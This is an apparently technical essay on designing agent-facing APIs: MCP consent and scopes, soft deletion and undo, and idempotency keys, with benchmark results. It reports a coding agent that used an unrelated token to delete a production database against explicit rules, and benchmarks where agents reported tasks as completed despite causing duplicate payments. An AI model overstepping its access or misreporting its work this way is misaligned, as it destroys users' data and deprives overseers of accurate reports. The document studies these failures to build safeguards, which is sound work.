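Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed statements called mandates. If the user is present for the purchase, they sign a mandate covering the exact items and price. If the agent will make the purchase later, the user signs a mandate in advance with conditions such as a price limit. A merchant or payment company can check the signature without trusting the agent, but the signature proves consent only if the agent can't use the signing key.

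### Questions and scope requests in MCP

The Model Context Protocol lets a server ask the user a question during a tool call, a feature called elicitation. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines two modes. In one of them, form mode, the server sends a message and a set of fields, and the client shows them to the user and returns the answers.

A Model Context Protocol blog post about the July 2026 revision gives "Delete 3 files?" as an example of a question a server can ask. Under that revision, a server can ask only while handling a client request, so every question traces back to something the user or agent started. The server returns a result marked `input_required`, and the client collects the answer and resends the original call with the answer attached.

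Form mode fails the second condition because the client supplies the answer. The server can't distinguish a harness that asks the user from one that accepts everything automatically. The client also sends back a value called `requestState`, which the server uses to resume the operation. In the blog's example, this value is an encoded list of the three files, which anyone can decode and change. A server that relies on such a value should sign it or keep its own copy, because otherwise the client could return a list of thirty files after a person approved the deletion of three.

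In URL mode, which MCP added in November 2025, the server sends a link and the user answers on a web page. The client must show the full address, get the user's consent before opening it, and open the page where neither the client nor the model can read it. MCP requires this mode for passwords and payment credentials. The Agent Client Protocol is separate from MCP, but its *elicitation stabilized* (2026) reports that it now supports both modes too.

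If the client returns "accept" in URL mode, the user has only agreed to open the link. According to Model Context Protocol, the July revision removed the message that notified the client when the user had finished. The client now repeats the original call, and the server checks whether the interaction is complete.

An invoice service could use such a page to confirm the deletion of 140 customers, but it must verify who is answering. MCP forbids links that open a page already logged in, and it requires the server to check that the user who opens the page is the one who started the request. Without that check, an attacker could start a request and trick someone else into completing it.

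An agent with its own web browser can open the page and click "Approve" if that browser is logged in as the bookkeeper. The page should require something that the agent can't supply, such as a fingerprint on the bookkeeper's phone. Servers aren't allowed to send links to clients that don't support URL mode, so for those clients the service should refuse the deletion rather than fall back to a form.

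MCP uses the term "step-up authorization" for requesting additional scopes. If a token lacks a scope that an operation needs, the server should return a 403 error that names the missing scope, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). The client should ask the user to grant the scope, then retry the call. Model Context Protocol dates this incremental consent to the November 2025 revision.

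Granting a scope differs from confirming one operation because the agent can reuse the scope. If the bookkeeper grants `payments:write` for one bill, the agent can also use it for the next. WorkOS, which sells login software, points out that MCP has no standard way to demand a fresh login. If a provider uses a scope request to force one, the agent gains privilege.

### Token scope

A confirmation covers one operation, whereas a token's scopes determine what the agent can do without asking. An invoice service could give an agent that chases late payments a token that expires after an hour and only lets it read one company's invoices and draft reminders. The service would then reject mistaken calls outside those limits without anyone having to review them. The short lifetime also limits how long someone could misuse a leaked token. The expiry restricts the agent less if its harness has a refresh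 token, which the harness can exchange for new access tokens.

Even so, agents often get broader tokens than they need. If a server's first refusal doesn't name any scopes, an MCP client should request every scope on the server's published list. *lit mcp authorization*, a summary of the protocol, explains that general-purpose clients usually don't know enough about a service to choose scopes. The list is meant to contain only the scopes that basic use requires, so a provider that lists all its scopes will hand out broad tokens by default.

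Scopes also accumulate, because an MCP client that requests a new scope should request its earlier ones again to avoid losing them. This avoids repeated prompts, but a long-running agent can end up with every permission it has ever needed. For fresh logins, Bertocci and Campbell suggest that a program can keep both the old token and the stronger one and choose between them for each call, and a harness could do the same with scopes.

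Poor support for incremental consent gives developers a reason to request every permission at the start. In February 2026, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026) that the tool offered no way to grant another scope during a session, so the user had to log out and repeat the whole consent process. *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a discrepancy between MCP's rule and OpenAI's instructions for app developers. MCP's Ruby library gained client support for incremental consent only in June 2026, through koic's change *Re-run OAuth flow on 403 insufficient_scope (step-up)* (2026).

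Server developers also need a convenient way to enforce narrow scopes. SamMorrowDrums (2026) proposed in *OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)* that servers declare the scopes each tool requires, so that the server can check the token before running the tool.

Some credentials never go through this process. MCP servers that run on the user's machine and communicate through standard input and output should take their credentials from the local environment, which often means a key that someone created once and left there. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a feature that lets an administrator authorize a connector once, after which employees inherit access through their existing groups. Employees don't have to set up access themselves, but the administrator has to judge how much access everyone in a group needs. Some services issue tokens with far more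 authority than the task requires, as happened in the PocketOS case.

### Objections to requiring a person's approval

When a job runs unattended, no user is present to confirm an action or grant extra authorization. MCP allows a client acting on its own behalf to give up when it lacks a scope, so a nightly payment run might stop. The European rule instead lets people approve some payments in advance. A payer who sets up a series of equal payments to the same payee must authenticate at the start, but the bank can skip authentication for later payments in the series. Banks can also skip it for payments to payees on a list that the payer has already approved.

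An invoice service could similarly let the bookkeeper approve in advance payments of up to €2,000 each and €10,000 a month to listed suppliers. Any other payment would wait until the bookkeeper was available, so some bills might be paid late.

The agent can also influence what the approver reads. It might tell the bookkeeper to expect a routine request, or write a misleading binding message. The service can reduce this risk by building the approval screen from its own records and labeling any explanation from the agent as such.

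But the agent may also have influenced those records. If it entered the wrong bank account for Acme Paper last week, the approval screen will show the right name beside the wrong account. The European rule requires authentication when a payer changes the list of trusted payees. An invoice service should likewise require approval for changes to a supplier's bank details. The person approving the change can then check the new account against a bill or call the supplier.

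Services also can't distinguish an agent from a script that holds the same token. MCP clients should now identify themselves in each request, but any program can claim to be a particular client. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that OAuth records consent only once, when the person grants access, but the agent may act hundreds of calls later. It concludes that the agent layer is responsible for checking whether the owner still wants an action.

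Unlike the service, the agent layer has access to the conversation, but it can't stop another program from using the token. A service doesn't need to identify the caller if it requires the same approval for every caller. Requiring approval would interrupt existing scripts, so a provider could offer them separate credentials with limits that a person has approved in advance.

Finally, people pay less attention to requests that come often. Hospital clinicians dismiss most of the alerts they see, and a bookkeeper who gets forty requests a day may start approving them without reading them. Bertocci and Campbell warn that strict requirements can cause frequent prompts, and that a malicious service might abuse the ability to trigger them. CIBA offers some protection against unwanted requests by letting the authorization server require a secret code known to the user before it contacts their phone.

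The European rule reduces authentication requests by letting banks skip them for online payments of up to €30. The exemption ends when payments since the last authentication exceed €100 in total or five in number, depending on which limit the bank applies. An invoice service could similarly let agents edit drafts freely and interrupt the bookkeeper only for large payments, changes to bank details and irreversible deletions.

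## Operations that are reversible by default

An operation is reversible by default if an ordinary call to it can be undone, and a caller needs extra permission to remove the ability to undo it. A service with fewer irreversible operations has to interrupt people for approval less often. For example, if agents can delete invoices only by moving them to a trash folder, the bookkeeper doesn't have to approve each deletion, because one call restores an invoice deleted by mistake.

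### Restoration and compensation

Waghmare and Sufi require exact restoration for their class R1. The class has three conditions: a full record of the earlier state exists, the caller can already write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

An audit log that records every old due date meets the first condition, but it doesn't help an agent that has no permission to edit the invoice again. If a customer saw the wrong date and scheduled a payment based on it, the third condition fails, even if the agent can restore the old date.

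A compensating action leaves a difference that the caller has agreed to accept. If an agent pays a bill twice and the supplier returns the second payment, the balance is right again, but the bank statement has two extra entries and the company went without the money for a few days. Even a purely technical undo can leave something behind. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, a tool created a SQLite table with automatically numbered rows. Dropping the table left an empty internal table that SQLite had added for the numbering. The difference hardly matters, but the database was not exactly as before, so their registry classifies table creation as compensable.

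A provider should therefore promise restoration only when all three conditions hold. For a compensating action, the provider must state what the action costs and which effects remain afterward.

### Soft deletion

Google's API design convention *Soft delete* (AIP-164) describes the most common kind of undo. The delete operation marks a record as deleted but keeps it, and returns the record instead of an empty reply. The record should include a `delete_time` and a `purge_time`, when the service will permanently remove it. An `undelete` operation restores the record. The service can keep deleted records indefinitely or for a fixed period, such as 30 days, but it should document which.

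Lists omit deleted records unless the caller asks for them, but a request for a specific record returns it even if it has been deleted. An agent can therefore check what it has deleted, although a model that overlooks the `DELETED` state might mistake a deleted invoice for a live one.

In April 2026 Google added a separate operation, `expunge`, for immediate permanent deletion. It works on live records as well as deleted ones, so a caller can use it to skip the trash. Services must therefore put it behind its own permission. That permission, like `empty_trash` in the first section's example, doesn't belong in an agent's credential.

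Soft deletion has drawbacks. A deleted record keeps its identifier, so a program that deletes something and then tries to recreate it under the same name has to call `undelete` instead. Soft-deleting a production database also takes it offline, and restoring it later doesn't undo the outage.

The agent can also destroy data without deleting anything, for example by saving an invoice with every field blank.

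### Saved versions and undo contexts

Versioned writes protect against data loss from overwriting. The service keeps the old version of an invoice whenever someone saves a new one. If an agent saves a blank invoice as version 7, restoring version 6 creates a version 8 with the same contents as version 6. Version 7 stays in the history, so the agent can undo the restoration too.

A service can also restore data into a separate copy. Railway, a cloud hosting company, does this when a customer restores a database to an earlier point in time, so the customer can check the restored data before using it.

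*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar record for a command shell that takes instructions in ordinary language. Some existing systems hold a command's changes in a separate layer, and other programs can't read them until the user accepts them. NaSh would write changes to the real files immediately and keep the old versions in the layer. Users could then keep working and undo a single command much later, unless the system had discarded that command's layer to free disk space.

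For calls to outside services, Gyawali and colleagues suggest that the developer of each operation also write a routine that undoes it, which they call an undo stub. Every response would include an undo context, containing the limits on undoing that particular call and the information needed to start. A service that calls other services would combine their undo contexts with its own and pass on the earliest deadline. Suppose the invoice service keeps deleted invoices for 30 days, but stores attachments with a company that keeps deleted files for only 7. Its promise to restore both can last only min(30, 7) = 7 days:

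```json
{
  "invoice_id": "1041",
  "state": "DELETED",
  "undo": {
    "tool": "restore_invoice",
    "undo_id": "un_7fk2",
    "deadline": "2026-12-12T10:00:00Z",
    "restores": ["invoice", "attachments"],
    "does_not_restore": ["reminders that fell due in the meantime"]
  }
}
```

The context comes with the response, so unlike a fixed flag in the schema, it can differ between two calls to the same tool. Gyawali and colleagues sketch this design but don't test it. They expect that some calls will have no undo, and that a cloud service might reverse an action but not the payment for it.

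### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, take payments and track vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, where developers try out changes. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account of what followed.

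The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files, at PocketOS's host, Railway. It looked for an API token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent then sent Railway a single request:

```text
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
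```

The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds. Crane says that Cursor's prompt and the project's rules both forbade destructive actions that nobody had asked for. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence of the cause, but Railway published the same command and doesn't dispute that the agent sent it.

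The backups seemed to be gone too, and the most recent copy Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars from companies that no longer had a record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. When he published his account that day, Railway still hadn't told him whether it could recover the data.

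The deletion could be reversed. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the recovery took two days. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both said the restoration took 30 minutes once Cooper was involved, so most of the two days passed before he began. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovered data as apparently complete.

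Railway's main reply came from its employee Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two sides differ on several points:

| | Crane, before the recovery | Railway, after it |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | Railway kept them in the same volume, so the call deleted them | The call made them look unavailable, and Railway also keeps disaster backups off site |
| Token | Every token has full access to the API | Narrower tokens existed, but the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious |
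| Confirmation | The API should have demanded one that an agent can't supply | The API treated the call like one from any script, and the agent had used an old endpoint |

Railway had warned in its documentation before the incident that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway restored.

Although PocketOS got its data back, the deletion was not reversible. A record of the earlier state existed, but neither the agent nor Crane could restore it. By the time Railway did, renters had already arrived to pick up their cars.

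### Why the dashboard had an undo and the API did not

Eight months before the incident, Railway (2025) introduced a way to recover volumes deleted in the dashboard. Railway waited 48 hours before destroying a deleted volume and emailed the customer a link to restore it. The API's `volumeDelete` operation skipped the wait. Abdelwahab explains that the API had always run operations as soon as an authenticated caller requested them, and that customers' deployment scripts relied on this. A reply in sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, confirms that dashboard deletions took a different path from the one the agent used.

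That arrangement makes sense if people using a dashboard make mistakes and scripts have been tested. An agent uses the same interface as a script but can misunderstand a task like a person.

Railway had a warning eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes how a customer with two conflicting volumes tried to delete one with `volumeDelete` and chose the one with the production data. A Railway employee replied that the API gave no grace period and quoted the documentation, which said the deletion was permanent but did not prevent either deletion.

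Within days of the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed `volumeDelete` so that it also waits 48 hours before deleting a volume. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) says this stops "a runaway script or an overeager agent" from wiping data with one request. Railway also delayed the deletion of the backups. Callers don't have to opt in, so the delay protects a customer even if their agent has no information about it.

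Railway's 48-hour grace period covers deleting a volume but not wiping it, which erases the data but keeps the volume. In May, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in *Production Data Loss* that they had replaced a volume by accident. According to the reply, the grace period applied only if the customer had deleted the original volume rather than wiped it. In August, Railway's documentation still said that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. A provider has to give the same protection to every operation that can destroy data.

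The length of the window also matters. Crane noticed the deletion within ten minutes, but a 48-hour window that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, before anyone at a company that closes at weekends has seen the email. A provider could count working days instead.

It also isn't clear whether an agent can use the undo. Abdelwahab says the API now has it, but in *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026), Railway's automated reply sends the customer to the emailed link. If that link is the only way to undo a deletion, an agent can't repair its own mistake, and the deletion meets Waghmare and Sufi's second condition for the account holder but not for the agent.

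### Undoing without erasing later work

PocketOS resumed operations using its three-month-old backup while it waited. Any bookings customers entered in those two days would be missing from the recovered database, so simply switching back to it would lose them.

The definition of recoverability in the first section compares the state before the agent's calls with the state after recovery. That is sufficient only if nobody else changes anything in between. If *c* is the agent's mistake and *w* is a colleague's later change, a good recovery *r* satisfies

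*r*(*w*(*c*(*s*))) =_B *w*(*s*).

The result should be what the colleague's change alone would have produced.

Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. The first restored the whole saved file. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third was a three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version to find out who changed what. Each case gave the same result on all four variants of the file they tested.

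| What happened after the agent's edit | Whole file restored | Restored only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Edit undone | Edit undone | Edit undone |
| A later edit to another paragraph | Edit undone, later work erased | Left for a person | Edit undone, later work kept |
| A later edit to the same line | Edit undone, later work erased | Left for a person | Left for a person |

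They also tested Git, which programmers use to record versions of their code as a series of commits. The documented undo for a commit, a "soft reset" to the previous one, worked for an ordinary commit. When the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the reset brought back the files but lost Git's markers for the pending merge, so committing again would record an ordinary change instead of a merge. In another test, a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, so going back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

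In SQLite, the researchers undid the creation of a table by dropping it. This returned the database to its exact original state, but it also deleted a row that someone had added to the table in the meantime. A check that compares only the states before and after would have counted this as a success.

A conditional reverse update avoids that problem for changes to existing records. Suppose an agent moved the due date of invoice 1042 from 15 December to 15 January, and the service saved the old value. It can undo the change with:

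```sql
UPDATE invoices SET due_date = '2026-12-15'
WHERE id = 1042 AND due_date = '2027-01-15';
```

If a colleague has since chosen a third date, the statement matches no rows and the colleague's date stays. In the experiments, these updates restored the agent's row without affecting later changes to other rows.

The same tool call can also be recoverable in one environment but not in another. After a browser tab with an unsaved draft was closed and reopened, Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost text from a rich editor.

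Waghmare and Sufi chose small local cases to test particular undo claims, so their results show how an undo can fail but don't measure how often it does. Each later edit was finished before the undo began, so they did not test simultaneous changes.

### Effects that outlast an undo

Trofimov and Novikov call an effect that survives an aborted task "uncompensated residue." This happens when a compensating action does not exist, is not run, or repairs only part of the effect. In their travel example, the agent finds that the trip exceeds the budget and cancels the hotel, but the non-refundable flight remains. Because stopping an agent does not reverse what it has already done, its harness also needs a list of those actions and how to reverse each one.

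An undo can succeed and still leave harm behind if an outsider has already reacted to the original action. Trofimov and Novikov call this "phantom compensation". Suppose an agent sends a supplier an order by mistake and withdraws it an hour later, after the supplier has bought the materials. The order is gone, but the supplier still has the materials, and none of the agent's tools can change that. The only general protection is to control when outsiders can see an effect, and none of the six agent systems that Trofimov and Novikov compared controls outsiders' reactions. Delaying an effect isn't always possible, since an agent negotiating a price can't learn the other side's answer without making an offer.

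Tasks with several irreversible effects are harder still. If a task has only one, the agent can do everything reversible first and leave the irreversible step until last. But suppose the agent has to pay a seller through a bank and file a binding transfer of ownership with a public registry. It must do one of these first, and if the second then fails permanently, it can neither complete the task nor undo the first. No program that only calls the two tools can rule this out.

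The bank and the registry could rule it out by using a shared protocol. Each would first prepare its step and guarantee that it can finish, and neither would carry out its step until it had received both guarantees. Database designers call this the atomic commitment problem. Trofimov and Novikov argue for these limits from their definitions and leave formal proofs for later.

### Four hard cases

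A service can make sending email reversible by holding each outgoing message for ten minutes. Cancelling a message during the hold fully undoes the send, because no outsider has seen it. The hold helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, so a service might release a message to one customer after ten minutes but hold a mailing to 5,000 customers until the next morning.

A refund often serves as a compensating action, but an agent can also issue one by mistake. If it refunds the wrong $40 order, the company generally can't take the money back without the customer's agreement, so the second condition for restoration fails. Even if the customer agrees to pay again, their statement will show both the refund and a new charge. The service can avoid much of this by holding refunds until the end of the day and offering `cancel_refund` until then.

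Publishing a secret can't be undone. If an agent pastes a database password into a public support thread, deleting the post doesn't erase copies people have already made. The company has to replace the password, as many of Railway's customers had to do after an unrelated attack in October 2026. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) says the attacker obtained and decrypted customers' stored variables, which often contain passwords and API keys, from at most about 100,000 workspaces. *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026) warns customers of the database company Prisma that creating a new connection string leaves the old one working. A tool for replacing credentials should therefore disable the old one in the same operation. This prevents further use of the old credential but can't recall data that someone has already read.

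Privacy law can require permanent deletion. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand, in many circumstances, that a company erase their personal data, and a record that stays in a trash folder indefinitely hasn't been erased. The agent still doesn't need the ability to delete anything permanently. It can soft-delete the customer's record and file a request, and an authorized person can check the customer's identity and complete the erasure before the legal deadline.

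The service also has to erase the customer's data from the saved versions and copies that make other operations reversible. Restoring a backup made before the erasure would bring that data back, so the service can keep a list of erased record numbers outside the backups and delete those records again after every restoration.

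## Retries and unknown outcomes

A caller can properly undo an operation only if it knows that the operation happened. Suppose Acme owes €400 on invoice 1042 and has agreed to pay by card. An agent calls `charge_customer`, and the call times out after 30 seconds. The agent can't tell from the timeout whether the network lost the request and Acme has paid nothing, or the service charged the card and the network lost the reply.

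### Three wrong reactions

An agent that acts before it has resolved the outcome can repeat the operation, carry on as if it had succeeded, or try to reverse it. Each choice does harm in at least one of the two cases:

| Reaction | If the network lost the request | If the network lost the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Charge the card again | Acme pays once | Acme pays twice |
| Assume success | The company records a payment it never received | Acme pays once |
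| Refund €400 | The company gives Acme €400 that Acme never paid | The refund cancels the payment, and Acme still owes €400 |

Trofimov and Novikov name three errors: a duplicated effect, a missing effect and an orphaned compensation. They count a refund issued without checking for a charge as an error, even if the charge turns out to exist, because the agent was guessing. A refund tool can prevent this error by looking up the original charge and paying out only if it exists.

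Database operations can also have unknown outcomes, but the participants run a recovery protocol that eventually resolves them. An external tool usually has no such protocol, so the outcome stays unknown unless the tool provides a way to resolve it.

### Why a better model can't guarantee the right action

Wang describes the general problem behind the timed-out charge. Let *h* and *h*′ be two possible histories, *O*(*h*) what the agent observes through the interface after *h*, and *A*(*h*) the set of next actions that are safe after *h*. The agent is stuck if

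*O*(*h*) = *O*(*h*′) and *A*(*h*) ∩ *A*(*h*′) = ∅.

A lost request and a lost reply look the same to the agent, and if it has to finish the task, no action is safe in both cases. Because its observations are the same, it makes the same choice, or chooses with the same probabilities, so it can't be certain to act correctly in both. A better model might guess right more often by estimating that lost replies are more common than lost requests, but it still can't guarantee the right action. If the agent doesn't have to finish the task, it can safely report the charge as unresolved in either case.

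The interface can help by providing evidence that distinguishes the two histories, or by making the same action safe in both.

Checking `list_charges` before retrying prevents a duplicate if the first charge has already gone through, but it can fail if the first request is still in progress. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that no policy based only on checking can avoid this failure.

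Suppose the charge times out at *t*₀. In the first case, the service never carries it out. In the second, the service carries it out at *t*₀ + *δ*. New charges take *λ* to appear in the list. Any policy that always completes the task within *T* in the first case must send a second charge by *t*₀ + *T*. If *δ* > *T* + *λ*, every check up to then gives the same result in both cases, so the policy also sends a second charge in the second case. The original charge then goes through as well, and Acme pays twice.

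The agent can avoid this if the service guarantees that no request takes longer than Δ. The agent then waits until *t*₀ + Δ + *λ*, checks the list, and charges the card again only if no charge appears. But few APIs document such a limit.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key makes retrying safe in both worlds. It is an identifier sent with a request so that the service carries out repeats of it only once. For Acme's payment, it works as follows:

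1. Before the first attempt, the harness generates a random key for this charge and saves it.
2. The service looks up the key and finds nothing. It stores the key with a fingerprint of the arguments, such as a checksum, and marks the request as running.
3. The service charges the card and stores the result under the key. The network loses the reply.
4. The harness sends the same request again with the same key.
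5. The service finds the key, checks that the fingerprint matches, and returns the stored result without charging the card again.

If the first request never arrived, the service treats the request in step 4 as new and charges the card once. The service has to look up and store the key in a single operation, because otherwise two copies arriving together could both find no stored key.

*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) proposes standard responses for web services. It was still a working-group draft when Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026) updated it in October.

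| Request | Recommended response |
|---|---|
| Same key and arguments, first request finished | The stored result |
| Same key and arguments, first request still running | Error 409 |
| Same key, different arguments | Error 422 |
| No key where the service requires one | Error 400 |
| New key, same arguments | Carry out the operation again |

The service refuses changed arguments because it has no good alternative. If the agent repeats the €400 charge as €40 under the same key, returning the stored result would hide the change, and carrying out the request could charge Acme a second time.

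As the last row shows, generating a new key for each retry gives no protection against duplicate charges, because the service treats a request with a new key as a new operation. The key has to identify the intended charge and stay the same for every attempt.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) calculates the idempotency key from the agent's identity, the action, its arguments and a time interval. A harness can then recreate the key without storing it. But a retry in the next interval gets a new key, and two intentional, identical payments in the same interval get the same key. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* suggests either a random key or one based on an object such as a shopping cart.

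A service that requires a key still fails the replace-the-caller test, because a caller can send a new key with every retry. The invoice service can avoid this problem by allowing only one charge per invoice, whether running or completed. The invoice number then serves as the key, and the caller can't change it without naming a different invoice. If customers may pay in installments, the service also needs a number for each installment.

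Li's second proposition gives conditions under which keys are sufficient to make a request take effect exactly once. The service must carry out the request for each key at most once, return the original outcome for repeats, and resume an interrupted batch where it stopped. The caller must resend the request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgment. Every copy of the request carries the same key, including any copy still in progress, so at most one takes effect. Resending until an acknowledgment arrives ensures that at least one does.

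Real services don't always meet these conditions. Stripe, a payments company, keeps keys for at least 24 hours and may then delete them. Once a key is deleted, a request that reuses it can charge the card again. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that version 1 of its API stores the status code and body of the first response, even if that response is a server error, so a caller that keeps resending the request would get the same error each time. Version 2 instead tries to complete the failed work.

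### Status queries

A status query such as `get_charge_status(key)` lets the agent check what happened to a particular request. But a "not found" result alone doesn't justify a new charge, because the first request may still be on its way. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) counts a retry as justified only if a valid key protects it or there is proof that the first attempt had no effect and can't have one later.

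The service should therefore distinguish between charges that are running, completed, or permanently failed, and keys it has never received. For an unknown key, it could also offer `cancel_charge(key)`, which blocks the key so that the service refuses the original request if it arrives late. The agent could then safely start a new charge. Cancelling changes the service's state, so it is a write.

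MCP's tasks feature returns a handle that the client can use to check the status of a long-running operation. Trofimov and Novikov point out that the network can also lose the reply containing the handle. The client then can't tell whether the task started, so the same problem occurs one request earlier.

### Operations that are safe to repeat

Idempotent operations, such as setting an invoice's due date, need no key. According to AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests*, terminating a virtual server is idempotent by default, while some other operations need a token from the caller.

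This protection can fail if someone makes another change between the attempts. Suppose the first request to set a due date of 15 January is delayed and the retry succeeds. A colleague then changes the date to 1 February, but the delayed request arrives and changes it back. This can happen even if the tool is idempotent in the sense that MCP's `idempotentHint` describes.

Li's later paper, *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026), reproduces this on real MCP servers. The reference file server marks `write_file` as idempotent. In one test, Li paused an old attempt to write "AO", let a retry finish, and then wrote "B-EXPANDED". After the old attempt resumed, the file contained "AOEXPANDED", which nobody had asked for. In another test, `git_reset` removed a change, but a delayed `git_add` put it back, and it went into the next commit.

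For records such as invoices, the service can prevent this with the required `version` argument described earlier, because the delayed request carries an old version.

### What agents do after a failure

LIMBO, the benchmark in Li's first paper, measures how agents handle unknown outcomes. It simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment, and injects twelve kinds of fault. It then compares what the agent did with a record of every effect, so a duplicate charge counts even if the agent later refunds it. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models, using a minimal harness and three production ones: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI.

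When a reply was lost, the six frontier models usually checked whether the write had taken effect, and they duplicated it in only 0.5% of episodes. When the service returned a server error even though the write had succeeded, they duplicated it in 8%. Two weaker models duplicated the write in 18% and 47% of episodes in these two situations.

Checking helped much less when the original request was still in progress. The frontier models then duplicated the write in 56% of episodes, with rates from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. When the network delivered a request twice, 74% of their episodes had a duplicate write. This rate was nearly the same for every model because the agent saw an ordinary success and had no reason to check.

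Giving models a way to check could lead to more duplicate writes. After faults in which the write took effect, frontier models duplicated 28% of non-idempotent writes when they could check an up-to-date list, but only 13% when they had no way to check. They trusted the list even though it couldn't show a request still in progress, whereas without it they usually asked the simulated human operator, who could see what had happened.

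In the original setup, only two of the eleven non-idempotent write paths accepted keys. Li then made keys available on every such write and tested four models again:

| Fault | Duplicates with few keys available | Duplicates with keys on every write |
|---|---|---|
| Lost reply | 9% | 4% |
| Server error after a successful write | 21% | 6% |
| Batch interrupted halfway | 25% | 0% |
| Request still in progress | 61% | 9% |
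| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

Across all the faults in this comparison, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The agents attached keys in 98% of episodes without help from the harness. The remaining duplicates support Li's second proposition. When the original request was still in progress, none of the 432 retries that reused its key caused a duplicate. Of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key, 68% caused a duplicate. Two agents changed the key for the retry, for example by adding `-retry1`, and both caused duplicates.

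Waiting was a good substitute for keys only when the delay was short and predictable. When the original request always took effect after 90 seconds, a harness that waited 120 seconds before checking produced exactly one effect in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour did so in only 84%, and episodes took 50 simulated minutes on average. With keys on every write, agents produced exactly one effect in 92% of episodes and took about a minute.

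The choice of harness alone made little difference to the overall duplicate rate, which was between 26% and 30% for all four harnesses. But some retry features made outcomes worse. When the client software automatically repeated failed requests before the model saw the error, the share of episodes with exactly one effect fell from 72% to 50%. In another test, the model received a message that the harness would verify a write before any identical retry. GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator less often, and its duplicate rate when requests were still in progress rose from 50% to 71%.

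Every task ended with an instruction to perform each action exactly once, which an ordinary user is unlikely to include. When Li removed that instruction for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could resolve, and from 58% to 71% for requests still in progress.

RetryBench provides another reason not to let the model choose the key. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the original key, an explanation of how keys worked, and a second key that would not prevent a duplicate. Luna reused the original key in 10 of 40 trials when the second was labeled "Candidate recovery key", compared with 39 of 40 when it was labeled "Alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. A harness that saves the original key and attaches it automatically avoids this mistake with any model.

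### Changing only the interface

LIMBO shows how much keys help when other features of the services stay the same. Wang's AFT-Bench tests several interface changes together, so it can't show how much of the 56.9-point reduction in duplicate effects mentioned in the first section came from keys alone. That reduction was measured across 72 pairs of runs that differed only in the interface, with a 95% confidence interval from 37.5 to 76.4 points.

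In a separate comparison, stronger safeguards reduced unsafe commits by 50.0 points. An unsafe commit is a change that the service should have refused because the record had changed or the agent had lost permission since it planned the action. Wang repeated the main safety tests on a real SQLite database, where the weaker interfaces allowed nine duplicate effects and three unsafe commits, and the stronger ones allowed none.

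The benefit depended on the model and on the safeguard. GPT-5.6 Sol gained less from the protection against duplicates than Qwen 3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro did. A tool for verifying the final result reduced incorrect claims by 35.4 points for Qwen and 47.9 for DeepSeek, but made no difference for GPT, which already reported its results cautiously. None of the three models could recover from an interrupted operation unless the interface let them resume it, because even a careful model can't reconstruct information that the interface doesn't provide.

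Both benchmarks inject faults, so their results can't show how often agents cause duplicates in ordinary use. A service whose requests rarely get stuck will see a far lower rate than LIMBO's 56%. The simulated services also handle keys correctly, whereas a real service may have bugs, delete keys too early, or pass a request to another company that doesn't accept keys. Li's tests on real servers cover some of these problems, but they use a few hand-picked cases on one computer.

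### When the outcome stays unknown

Even with keys, some outcomes remain unresolved. If a caller still has no result after 24 hours, Stripe advises against retrying with either the old key or a new one. The caller should look up the charge, check the request in Stripe's dashboard, and compare its records with Stripe's notifications of completed operations. These checks are easier if the original request included the company's own identifier, such as the invoice number. If the outcome is still unclear, the caller should contact Stripe before charging the customer again.

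An agent might not tell anyone that this work is necessary. Of the 1,279 episodes in LIMBO's main experiment that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed in 90%. In 80%, it also listed no operation as uncertain, although the final report had a field for this. If the harness saves every key with the result it received, it can flag any operation without a final result for the bookkeeper to check.

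## Separating development from production

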